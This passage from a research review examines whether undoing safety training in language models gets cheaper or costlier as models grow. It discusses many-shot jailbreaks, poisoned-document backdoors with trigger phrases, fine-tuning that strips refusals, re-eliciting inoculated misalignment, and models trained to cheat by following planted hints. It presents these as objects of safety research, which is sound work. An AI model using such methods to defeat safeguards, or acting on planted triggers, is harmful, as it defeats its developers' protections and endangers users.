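The example also shows that b can vary. If the large model is ten times the size of the small one, b is −1.2 in the first row and −1.6 in the second. With C = 4 and an easier target of 2, it is only −0.4. Stronger suppression could cancel the large model's disadvantage, but its C would have to be four times the small model's to bring the number of shots needed back to 1,024. These curves don't show whether developers achieve anything like that in practice.

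### A Bayesian version of the curve

The power law describes the curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from a mechanism instead. They treat the model as if it held several possible behaviors in mind, each with a prior probability, and revised these probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each example. With the demonstrated behavior marked + and the alternatives marked −, the expected probability of the next example after n shots is

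p(n) = [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors, the probabilities of each behavior before any examples. P⁺ is the probability of an example under the demonstrated behavior, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives. K is the learning efficiency, which sets how much the model updates on each example.

The formula is easier to read as odds. After n shots, the odds in favor of the demonstrated behavior are

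(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^(Kn)

Suppose the prior odds of the demonstrated behavior are 1 to 1,000, each example is twice as likely under that behavior as under the alternative, and K is 0.1. The odds become even after about 100 examples. If post-training lowers the prior odds to 1 to 10,000, it takes about 133 examples. With K at 0.2, the two figures are about 50 and 66, so the same post-training adds about 17 examples instead of 33.

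Under both laws, suppression gives less protection when the model learns faster. Raising C in the power law multiplies the number of shots needed, but cutting the prior by a given factor in the Bayesian law adds a fixed number of shots, however many the model needed before. If the Bayesian law is right, post-training that changes only the prior protects much less than the power law suggests.

The data do not clearly favor either the Bayesian law or the power law. In small pretrained models, the Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an average error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. On real models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

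### Fitted priors at different sizes

To test what post-training changes, they trained GPT-2-style models with 7.9 to 114 million parameters on artificial sequences. Five random processes generated the sequences, and each process represented one behavior. Only models with at least 22 million parameters learned from examples in the prompt, so this ability can be compared only across a fivefold range of sizes.

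They then fine-tuned each model on sequences from just one process and fitted the law again. The prior shifted abruptly to that process after a certain amount of fine-tuning, and larger models needed more. The probabilities within each process, which represent the model's knowledge of that behavior, changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size.

Given the same moderate dose of fine-tuning, a larger model therefore keeps more of its prior on the disfavored behaviors, and the law predicts that it needs fewer examples to return to them. This predicted advantage comes from weaker suppression, whereas in the Claude 2.0 results the larger models learned faster.

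Part of this size effect was an artifact in an earlier setup. When all the models trained for the same number of steps, the small ones had not finished learning, and fine-tuning seemed to change their knowledge much faster than that of larger models. Giving every model the same total computation removed most of that difference. The prior still shifted more slowly in larger models, but a trend among models below 115 million parameters is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

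Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one output over another in each pair. It had a broader effect than supervised fine-tuning, changing the probabilities within all the processes, including the favored one. Enough of this training made all the laws fit worse. Preference training may therefore come closer to removing a behavior, but in these experiments it also damaged the behavior it was supposed to promote.

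Their evidence from a real model is harder to interpret. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained version and concluded that post-training lowers the prior of harmful behavior without making it harder to learn from examples. However, the fitted efficiency K also changed, rising from 0.015 to 0.035 for harmful requests and falling from 0.109 to 0.026 for narcissistic answers. The fitted P⁺ for harmful requests fell from 0.85 to 0.39, and the speed of learning depends on K, P⁺ and P⁻ together. Post-training probably did not stop the model from learning harmful behavior in context, but the fitted values do not support the stronger claim that only the prior changed.

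The study also covered seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, a far better range for studying scale. But the fits were poor on harmful requests, with errors between 19% and 121% of the average probability, so any trend in K based on them would be unreliable.

### Overriding what pretraining taught

Other researchers have tested whether examples can make a model act against what it learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models classification tasks in which the examples carried the wrong labels, such as "negative" for a favorable film review. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model's accuracy would stay at its usual level if it ignored the examples and fall well below 50% if it followed them.

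With 16 examples per class, wrong labels in the prompt barely changed small models' accuracy. When all the labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and to as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models. This is somewhat surprising, because larger models have presumably learned the labels' meanings more firmly, so wrong examples should affect them less.

When the labels were arbitrary words, so that models could infer the task only from the examples, extra examples also helped large models more than small ones. That fits the higher k in the Claude 2.0 results.

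It is less certain how much of this is due to size. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, dropped only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which is circular if size is supposed to explain the behavior. PaLM offers a cleaner comparison because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, differ only in size.

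*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds some support with its results on small models. On two sets of film reviews, 52% to 53% of their predictions matched the reversed labels, which is about what guessing would give and close to what small models did in the earlier study. The paper also reports that small models never learn reversed labels, based on an override rate of exactly zero. But that rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible when there are only two labels, so any model would score zero.

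After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions), none of the PaLM models, even the one with 540 billion parameters, could get below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reversed this by fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. Models of every size then followed flipped labels much better, although the training had included none.

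These experiments are only an analogy for restoring a suppressed behavior. Their examples had to overcome something the model learned in pretraining, whereas examples that restore a suppressed behavior have to overcome post-training, and pretraining often favors the same behavior as the examples. The experiments still make it plausible that large models give more weight to examples in general. They also show that fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken this tendency, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training changes only the level of the curve.

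### Training that flattens the slope

The most direct challenge to the many-shot results is *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, in which Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. These mixed many-shot attacks, each ending in an appropriate response, with ordinary conversations and some harmless pattern-learning tasks. Unlike in the earlier study, fine-tuning changed the slope. On prompts that taught the model to insult users, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. Fine-tuning also essentially eliminated harmful responses at 48 shots, the most that reliably fitted in the context window.

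On one set of harmful requests, the curve still sloped downward after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate by extrapolation that the attack would begin to work on these requests at about 256 shots, four times what the model's context window can hold. The fine-tuned model kept its ability to learn harmless tasks from examples and refused fewer harmless requests than before.

The two studies' results may differ because the models were trained on different numbers of shots. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, while the later study trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48. A model might learn to resist examples only within the range covered in training. If so, the flat slope would not continue far beyond 65 shots, and developers would have to extend the training whenever they extend the context window.

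Even so, the result weakens the argument from scale. The required number of shots grows without limit as k approaches zero, so if training can bring k close to zero, how quickly large models naturally learn from examples matters much less. But the experiment used a single model. Finding out whether the method protects large models as well as small ones would require repeating the experiment at several sizes.

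Developers can also change the model's input rather than the model itself. In one test by Anil and colleagues, adding a written warning before and after the user's text cut the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anthropic reports more success with methods that classify or modify prompts than with fine-tuning, and had put some mitigations in place by April 2024. A curve measured without these defenses can therefore overstate how easily examples in the prompt restore suppressed behaviors in a deployed product.

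The curves may also be out of date. The size comparison comes from the Claude 2.0 family, which dates from 2023, when developers knew little about this weakness. Training later models against long attacks could have changed both C and k, and larger models might have received more of that training. The general finding that examples can counteract post-training is likely to hold for longer than any particular value of k.

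### Restoration by a single instruction

Sometimes a suppressed behavior can be restored without examples. In inoculation prompting, developers who have to fine-tune on flawed data add to every training example an instruction that openly asks for the flaw, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The model tends to learn the behavior as a response to the instruction, and shows it much less when the instruction is absent.

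In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied how the behavior comes back. They fine-tuned 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, which can cause the emergent misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein studied. On average, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without any instruction and 48.1% of the time with the instruction from training. Some less direct instructions also raised the rate.

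The wording of an instruction only partly predicted its effect. A better predictor was how closely the model's internal state, just before it began to answer, resembled its average state during the inoculated training. For misalignment, the rank correlation between this resemblance and the strength of the effect was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity of wording. In a second experiment, on writing in capital letters, the correlations with internal state were 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity of wording had a weak negative correlation at both sizes.

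Size made little difference to this pattern, but one model is only twice as large as the other, and Kwon and colleagues varied the instruction rather than the number of examples. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how restoration cost changes with size. They do show a weakness in measuring that cost in shots, because a behavior that returns after one well-chosen instruction needs zero shots in a model of any size, and the shot count leaves out the effort of finding the instruction.

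## The case that restoration cost hardly depends on scale

Three arguments support a scale exponent near zero. First, when a single instruction is enough to restore a suppressed behavior, as in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, a larger model can hardly require less effort. Second, in other experiments, about the same number of training examples changed small and large models alike. Third, there is evidence that the method of suppression matters more than model size. None of these arguments is based on direct measurements of restoration cost across a series of model sizes, so each requires a further inference.

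### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The largest experiment supporting the view that scale hardly matters concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into a model's training data to plant a behavior. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean more documents for a larger model because developers train larger models on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger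 appeared.

An attack counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

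If the attack required a fixed percentage of poisoned data, b would be 1, because the training data grew in proportion to the parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model would then have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the effect of 250 in the smallest model. The experiment clearly rules this out, but testing three doses can't show that b is exactly zero. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at every size, so the number needed could still differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models, which allows any b from about −0.3 to 0.3. The learning curves narrow this range somewhat, because models of every size learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

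A flat result could also come from two effects that cancel out. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, while the extra clean text they are trained on dilutes the poison. Souly and colleagues point out that even slight dilution would reconcile their result with the finding by Bowen and colleagues that larger models are more susceptible. But when Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, the attack worked about equally well. This suggests that there was little dilution, at least over that fourfold range of data.

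### Planted examples in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments in the same study come closer to restoration, because the trigger made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the trigger worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

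In another test, the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% at each of three dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples then adds only about five poisoned ones. (The formula is a rough guide. It puts the 80% mark at about 32 examples for the smallest dataset, fewer than they measured.)

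These runs varied the amount of clean data, not the size of the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more harmful examples than Llama, but OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause could be the training method, the learning rate or the model's size. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90, a bigger change than a hundredfold increase in clean data produced.

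The more basic problem is that these experiments, like the backdoor test by Bowen and colleagues, plant a new behavior instead of restoring an old one. The cost of restoration may depend on how much of the old behavior a larger model retains, and these experiments can't measure that because their models had nothing to retain. They come closer to measuring the cost of teaching the behavior to a control model that never learned it. The trigger for harmful answers is a mixed case, because the model could already produce such answers and only had to learn when to give them, but that test didn't use a series of model sizes.

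Gibberish is also unusually simple to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. If they do, larger models might have an advantage in learning those behaviors that they don't have with gibberish.

### Costs close to the floor

Restoring harmful answers can take so few examples that the number has little room to vary with scale. In an early demonstration, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Ten examples raised the share of harmful answers from about 2% to 89% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from almost zero to 50% in Llama. With 50 examples, the share was 87% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% in Llama.

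Both models are now old, but the gap between them, 39 points at ten examples and only 7 at 50, again shows how much a fixed-dose comparison depends on the dose. Even the gap at ten examples can't be attributed to size, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two models were fine-tuned on different systems.

Restoration can take even less training. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a tiny transformer with about 0.8 million parameters to complete a sentence with a secret string, then edited its weights to stop it from doing so. When they trained the edited versions on the secret again, its probability rose above 90% after one to three steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited. The unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two steps on the same measure, so the step count is too coarse to distinguish a model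 that has to recover the secret from one that doesn't.

That result depends on training on the secret itself. When Rupa and Andy trained the edited model only on background text that left the secret out, its probability of giving the secret stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps. For the direct test, they also don't report a control model that was never taught the secret, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from a surviving memory and how much from the ease of learning one short string.

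A hypothetical example shows how a floor hides a trend. Suppose b is −0.3 for two suppression methods, one weak and one strong, and researchers never test fewer than ten examples.

| Model size | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost after weak suppression | 8 examples | 4 examples | 2 examples |
| Measured cost after weak suppression | 10 or fewer | 10 or fewer | 10 or fewer |
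| True cost after strong suppression | 800 examples | 400 examples | 200 examples |

Weak suppression hides the exponent relating restoration cost to model scale, because every model passes the target at the smallest dose and the cost looks flat. The same exponent is easy to see after strong suppression. Counting training steps causes a similar problem, because the smallest possible count is one and a single step may process many examples.

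A floor is therefore compatible with a flat, falling or even gently rising cost. If cost falls with size, large models should reach the floor first, and results among them should then look flat. The flat view is still right on a narrower, practical point, whatever the exponent. Near the floor, it makes little difference to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights if undoing the safety training takes ten examples or two.

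Model size matters again once stronger protection raises the restoration cost above its minimum, as data filtering did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. There is less evidence that size makes little difference at these higher costs, though Glarou and Jaggi's token counts after unlearning hardly changed with size, and Zhao and colleagues saw similar recovery speeds across model sizes.

### Differences between suppression methods

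*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model trained this way may begin with a refusal but comply if something gets it past the opening words. If most safety training is this shallow at every model size, deeper training should raise the cost of restoration more than a change in size does.

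They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The hint then misled both models on about 70% of the questions that they answered correctly without it. Next, they suppressed the cheating with several methods, including supervised fine-tuning on honest answers and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. Their own variant of GRPO, PEARL, also makes the model continue from the beginning of a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering.

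After further fine-tuning on 2,000 cheating examples, the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B was 35.5% when cheating had been suppressed with supervised fine-tuning, 36.3% with GRPO and 21.8% with PEARL. The gap between supervised fine-tuning and PEARL was proportionally wider for the broad misalignment that can follow training on insecure code. When supervised fine-tuning had been used to suppress it, 2,000 examples of insecure code brought the rate of misaligned answers back to 7.2%. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2% even after 18,000 examples, and below 1.5% when three other models judged the answers.

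To reach a misalignment rate of 7%, the PEARL model would therefore need at least nine times as many examples as the other. If b were −0.3, two models would have to differ in size by a factor of about 1,500 to produce a ninefold difference in the number of examples needed. This is good evidence that the choice of method can matter more than any plausible size difference between models a developer might release.

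A direct comparison between the two models is much less favorable to the flat view. He and colleagues also trained the suppressed models on 6,000 reasoning examples that had nothing to do with cheating. The cheating rates afterwards were:

| Suppression method | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.1% | 4.5% | 6.6 points |
| GRPO | 12.4% | 5.2% | 7.2 points |
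| PEARL | 4.1% | 4.0% | 0.1 points |
| Gap between best and worst method | 8.3 points | 1.2 points | |

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of method. The GRPO row is a misleading measure of restoration because GRPO had failed to suppress the cheating in Qwen3-4B. That model still cheated at a rate of 74.8% before the reasoning examples, which then reduced the rate. In the other two rows, the suppression from supervised fine-tuning lasted better in Qwen3-4B, while the suppression from PEARL lasted equally well in both models.

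The best method also depended on the model. With 2,000 further cheating examples, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL in Qwen3-4B, the reverse of the result in GPT-OSS-20B. He and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning can directly target a narrow trigger like the hint. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the two models differed, because both had the same hint.

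Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with Qwen3-4B does not isolate the effect of scale, because the models also differ in pretraining data, post-training and architecture. It is also unclear which model should count as larger, because GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model that, by OpenAI's figures, uses about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, slightly fewer than Qwen3-4B.

A large effect of method also wouldn't show that the exponent is zero. In the formula cost = a × N^b, a better method can raise a without changing b. Restoration would then cost more at every size, but its cost could still fall as models grow. A developer needs to know b to predict whether a method that works today will protect a model ten times larger, and b can't be estimated from a comparison of methods at one size.

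### Forgetting within one model family

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on invented biographies, then applied two unlearning methods, MASC and SimNPO, to a tenth of the material. The larger models had memorized more before unlearning. Afterward, scores on the material to be forgotten fell into a similar range at every size, and the larger models kept more of their other knowledge. This gives some support to the view that restoration cost hardly depends on scale, because the larger models' stronger memorization did not leave more of the material in their answers.

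Part of this similarity comes from MASC's stopping rule, which ends training once the forgotten words no longer clearly dominate the model's alternatives. Each model trains until it meets that same condition. SimNPO has no such rule but produced the same pattern, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

The traces of memorized text inside models also seem to depend little on size. Rupa and Andy trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases, then tested it on passages left out of its training. In four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, its accuracy was 27 to 33 percentage points above that of a control comparison, with no consistent trend with size. But an untrained network of the smallest size showed a gap of 19 points, so much of the signal may come from the architecture. The models had also not undergone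 unlearning, and the ease of detecting a memory need not match the cost of restoring it.

The same caution applies to the forgetting scores, as a further test of MASC and SimNPO shows. The researchers rounded the weights of unlearned 7-billion-parameter models to four bits, a common way to save memory. Before unlearning, one of these models scored 99.7 out of 100 for verbatim recall of text from the Harry Potter books. Both methods reduced this to below 1. After rounding, without any retraining, the score was 0.9 for MASC and 71.3 for SimNPO. Two models with nearly the same forgetting score can therefore differ greatly in how easily the text comes back, so similar scores at different model sizes do not show that restoration costs the same.

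## The case that restoration cost can rise with scale

Most of the methods discussed so far suppress a behavior after the model has learned it in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi instead suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, and their results are the clearest measured case of restoration cost rising with scale. Larger models also seem to learn corrections from fewer examples, and some planted behaviors last longer in them, so their safety training may be harder to undo as well.

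### Suppression during pretraining

The method, called DETER, starts with a classifier that scores every pretraining document for medical content. Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-scoring documents, which together made up 20% of the text. On a test set, this deliberately wide cut caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it caught weren't medical.

The model then pretrains on the remaining 80%, with one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps. The suppression steps use gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the original text. Gradient ascent changes the weights so that the model predicts these documents worse. The ordinary steps protect the model's other abilities. The suppression steps add only about 2% to the computation.

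Tests of DETER's optimizer again show that a model's performance before an attack is a poor guide to its restoration cost. An optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes) keeps running averages of past updates, and DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. In a 224-million-parameter model, the loss on medical text rose by 25.2 with shared averages and by 8.1 with separate ones. Yet the model with shared averages took less fine-tuning to bring up to a normal level. It needed 2.5 times as much as a filtered model, while the model with separate averages needed 3.4 times as much.

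Glarou and Jaggi measured that cost as the number of tokens from medical articles in the PubMed database needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss. They compared DETER with three alternatives. Filtering removes the same 20% of the text and does nothing else. Token filtering hides individual medical tokens inside documents. RMU, the unlearning method used after pretraining, pushes the model's internal representation of medical text toward a random direction. The table gives the token counts in millions.

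| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The restoration cost after DETER rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but unevenly. Between neighboring sizes, the scale exponent b is about 0.3, then 1.4, then 0.4, so most of the increase comes between 224 and 521 million parameters. The rise was steadier in another set of runs, where suppression started only after 60% of pretraining. Restoration in the three smaller models then took 0.47, 0.79 and 1.83 million tokens, which gives a b of about 0.8 and then 1.0. The 521-million-parameter model showed this increase even though its suppression steps were gentler.

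The other rows of the table are weaker evidence about scale than they appear. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the costs after filtering and RMU amount to only two to four steps, and the drop from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens after filtering is less than one step. Costs this close to the minimum leave little room for a real trend to show. With a different optimizer, which needed more steps, the cost after filtering fell from 0.27 to 0.19 million tokens between the two smallest model sizes. This comparison covers one pair of models with one fine-tuning run each, but it suggests that the cost after filtering alone may well fall with size.

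### Other explanations for the rise

Some of the rise may come from larger models receiving more suppression training. All the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained for about nine times as many steps as the smallest. With one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, the smallest model received roughly 140 suppression steps and the largest roughly 1,260.

The larger number of medical tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Glarou and Jaggi gave RMU as many as DETER at each model size, and RMU's restoration cost didn't rise with size. Timing also seems to matter a great deal. When they applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, at 521 million parameters, the cost rose only about 6% above filtering alone, while DETER raised it 13.5-fold.

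They suggest that larger models might benefit more because suppression could start earlier in pretraining without doing as much harm. Early in pretraining, a model may use the same internal features for medicine and for much else, so gradient ascent damages both, but larger models may separate these features sooner. The evidence is mixed. Starting at the beginning of pretraining kept 83% of the resistance of a late start at 113 million parameters, 60% at 224 million and 85% at 521 million, with no clear trend. At 521 million, though, the early start did less damage to biology and general knowledge.

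Glarou and Jaggi also changed the settings for the largest model, which has 1,030 million parameters. To keep general performance comparable, they weakened each suppression step and raised the share of hidden tokens in token filtering from 15% to 20%. The weaker steps probably made the measured rise after DETER smaller, while the stronger token filter may account for much of the increase from 0.18 to 0.23 million. They also pretrained each model only once, so the averages over three fine-tuning runs don't capture variation between pretraining runs.

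A more basic problem is that the study measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to acquire withheld knowledge more than how much it needs to restore knowledge it once held. The filtered models had never learned much medicine, so fine-tuning mostly taught them something new. Even RMU was applied to an already filtered model, which had little medical knowledge left to suppress. Still, the largest DETER model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as its filtered counterpart, which is close to a never-taught control. Training can apparently make a subject harder to learn than if the model had never studied it.

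It is unclear whether the same would happen in a model that had learned medicine properly. At 113 million parameters, suppression without filtering raised the cost, but with a worse trade-off against general performance. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that filtering becomes more important at scale, because a larger model might have enough capacity to keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression steps. If they are right, the cost could rise less with size, or even fall, when the model has already learned medicine, which is the case that counts as restoration.

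The amount of fine-tuning needed also depends on the target. When the 521-million-parameter DETER model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed articles, it still did worse on medical questions, with a loss 2.32 higher on the correct answers. At 113 million parameters, the gap was 2.84. Closing this gap would take more fine-tuning at every size, but perhaps relatively less in larger models, so the amount needed might rise more slowly with scale if the target were based on questions.

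The largest model also has only about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the study uses medicine as a proxy for the hazardous subjects that developers worry about. Even 2.09 million tokens is very little fine-tuning. The study shows that restoration can require more fine-tuning as models grow, which rules out any general law that it must require less. The results don't establish whether the increase continues in models a hundred times larger.

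### Filtering at larger sizes

Glarou and Jaggi based their design on Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At the largest size, a token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

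This result measures the model's lack of knowledge before fine-tuning, so it supports a rising restoration cost less strongly than it appears to. The fine-tuning results are less favorable. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining computation, to catch up with an unfiltered model, whatever the method. The decline was steepest for RMU, which Rathi and Radford used instead of filtering, not in addition to it. That makes their RMU results closer to real restoration than those in the DETER study.

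The advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, and undoing token filtering took 13 times as many. Developers therefore have more reason to choose filtering over unlearning for a large model than for a small one, even if both protections weaken relative to pretraining.

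These figures also imply that token filtering cost nearly nine times as much to undo as document filtering, compared with about twice as much in the largest DETER models. The difference probably comes more from the filters than from model size. Glarou and Jaggi used a much wider document filter, which left less for token filtering to improve on.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest filtered models in this evidence, which have 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained these models on 550 billion tokens after a keyword filter had removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as unfiltered models withstood with post-training defenses such as circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

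Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged. We would expect this if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge the model still has, while filtering leaves little to restore. No defense in the study held up against fine-tuning combined with relevant documents in the prompt.

This result can't be combined with the DETER table to give a credible estimate of b, because the two studies measured different things. Undoing filtering took 0.10 million tokens at about one billion parameters in the DETER table and more than 300 million at 6.9 billion here, which would make b greater than 4. But the DETER figure is based on how well models predict medical articles, which improves quickly as a model picks up the style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models can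 answer specialist questions. They also trained models of only one size, so their study provides strong evidence that filtering can be hard to undo but none about how restoration cost changes with scale.

### Learning corrections from fewer examples

The argument from safety training has two steps. If larger models learn a correction from fewer examples, the same amount of safety training should correct them more thoroughly. A more thorough correction should then be harder to undo. There is decent evidence for the first step and much less for the second.

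Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion, all fine-tuned to classify text, for example as spam or not. In each round, they added strings of tokens to 200 texts to make the current model misclassify them, and put the altered texts in a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data.

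Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to become equally robust, but they needed more computation overall because each round used more. Their robustness also generalized a little more broadly. After training against strings at the end of a text, large models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared slightly earlier, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. Models of every size failed when the string came at the beginning.

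Larger models without adversarial training were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Pythia models generally took more attack iterations to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took a similar number.

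One of the tests involved refusals, which makes it closer to restoring a suppressed behavior. Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 chat models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, counting only harmful requests that each model had refused before the attack. The attack worked less often on larger models. They attribute this to larger models learning more from safety training, but Alibaba, which did that training, has not released its full details, so the training could also have differed between sizes. The many-shot results from Claude 2.0 showed the opposite trend, so the effect of size may depend on the kind of attack.

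### Measuring the cost of suppression

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint, tries to measure how the cost of a correction changes with size. For each kind of unwanted behavior, he defines a burden, the least data or computation that brings the behavior down to a fixed target:

burden = a × N^α

The formula has the same form as the one for restoration cost, but α describes the cost of suppressing a behavior, while b describes the cost of restoring it. Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to model size. Suppression takes a shrinking share of that budget if α is below 1 and a growing share if α is above 1.

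His framework also implies that extrapolating from small models can underestimate the burden for large ones. Suppose the total burden is 9 × n^0.2 + n^1.0, where n is model size relative to the smallest model. Around n = 1, the total grows with an exponent of only 0.28, because the slow-growing term is nine times the other. By n = 100, the fast-growing term dominates and the exponent is about 0.85. Extrapolation would underestimate restoration cost in the same way if that cost were a sum of this kind, but nobody has shown that it is.

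Canale preregistered his method and decision rule, then first applied the framework to Howe and colleagues' published data. He looked at eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and asked how much adversarial training it took to bring the attack's success rate on spam down to 10%.

The number of training examples needed fell with model size N as N^−0.42 (95% interval for the exponent, −0.52 to −0.31). In the same runs, the computation needed rose as N^0.60 (interval, 0.42 to 0.78). The exponents differ by about one because the computation per example grows roughly in proportion to model size. A model ten times larger would need about 38% as many examples but four times as much computation.

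Canale acknowledges that these estimates are weakened by a training procedure that changed with model size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. The attacks used in training grew stronger over those rounds, so small models spent many rounds facing weak attacks. This probably inflated their cost and made larger models look better. The four smallest models shared a procedure, but they give a compute exponent anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. Larger models probably need fewer examples, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

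### A pilot with four corrections

Canale then ran his own experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same training procedure at every size. He trained them to stop giving false answers, choosing risky answers to questions about matters such as seeking power, and agreeing with whatever view the user had stated. In chat versions with up to 14 billion parameters, he also planted a backdoor and tried to remove it, once with the trigger in the training data and once without.

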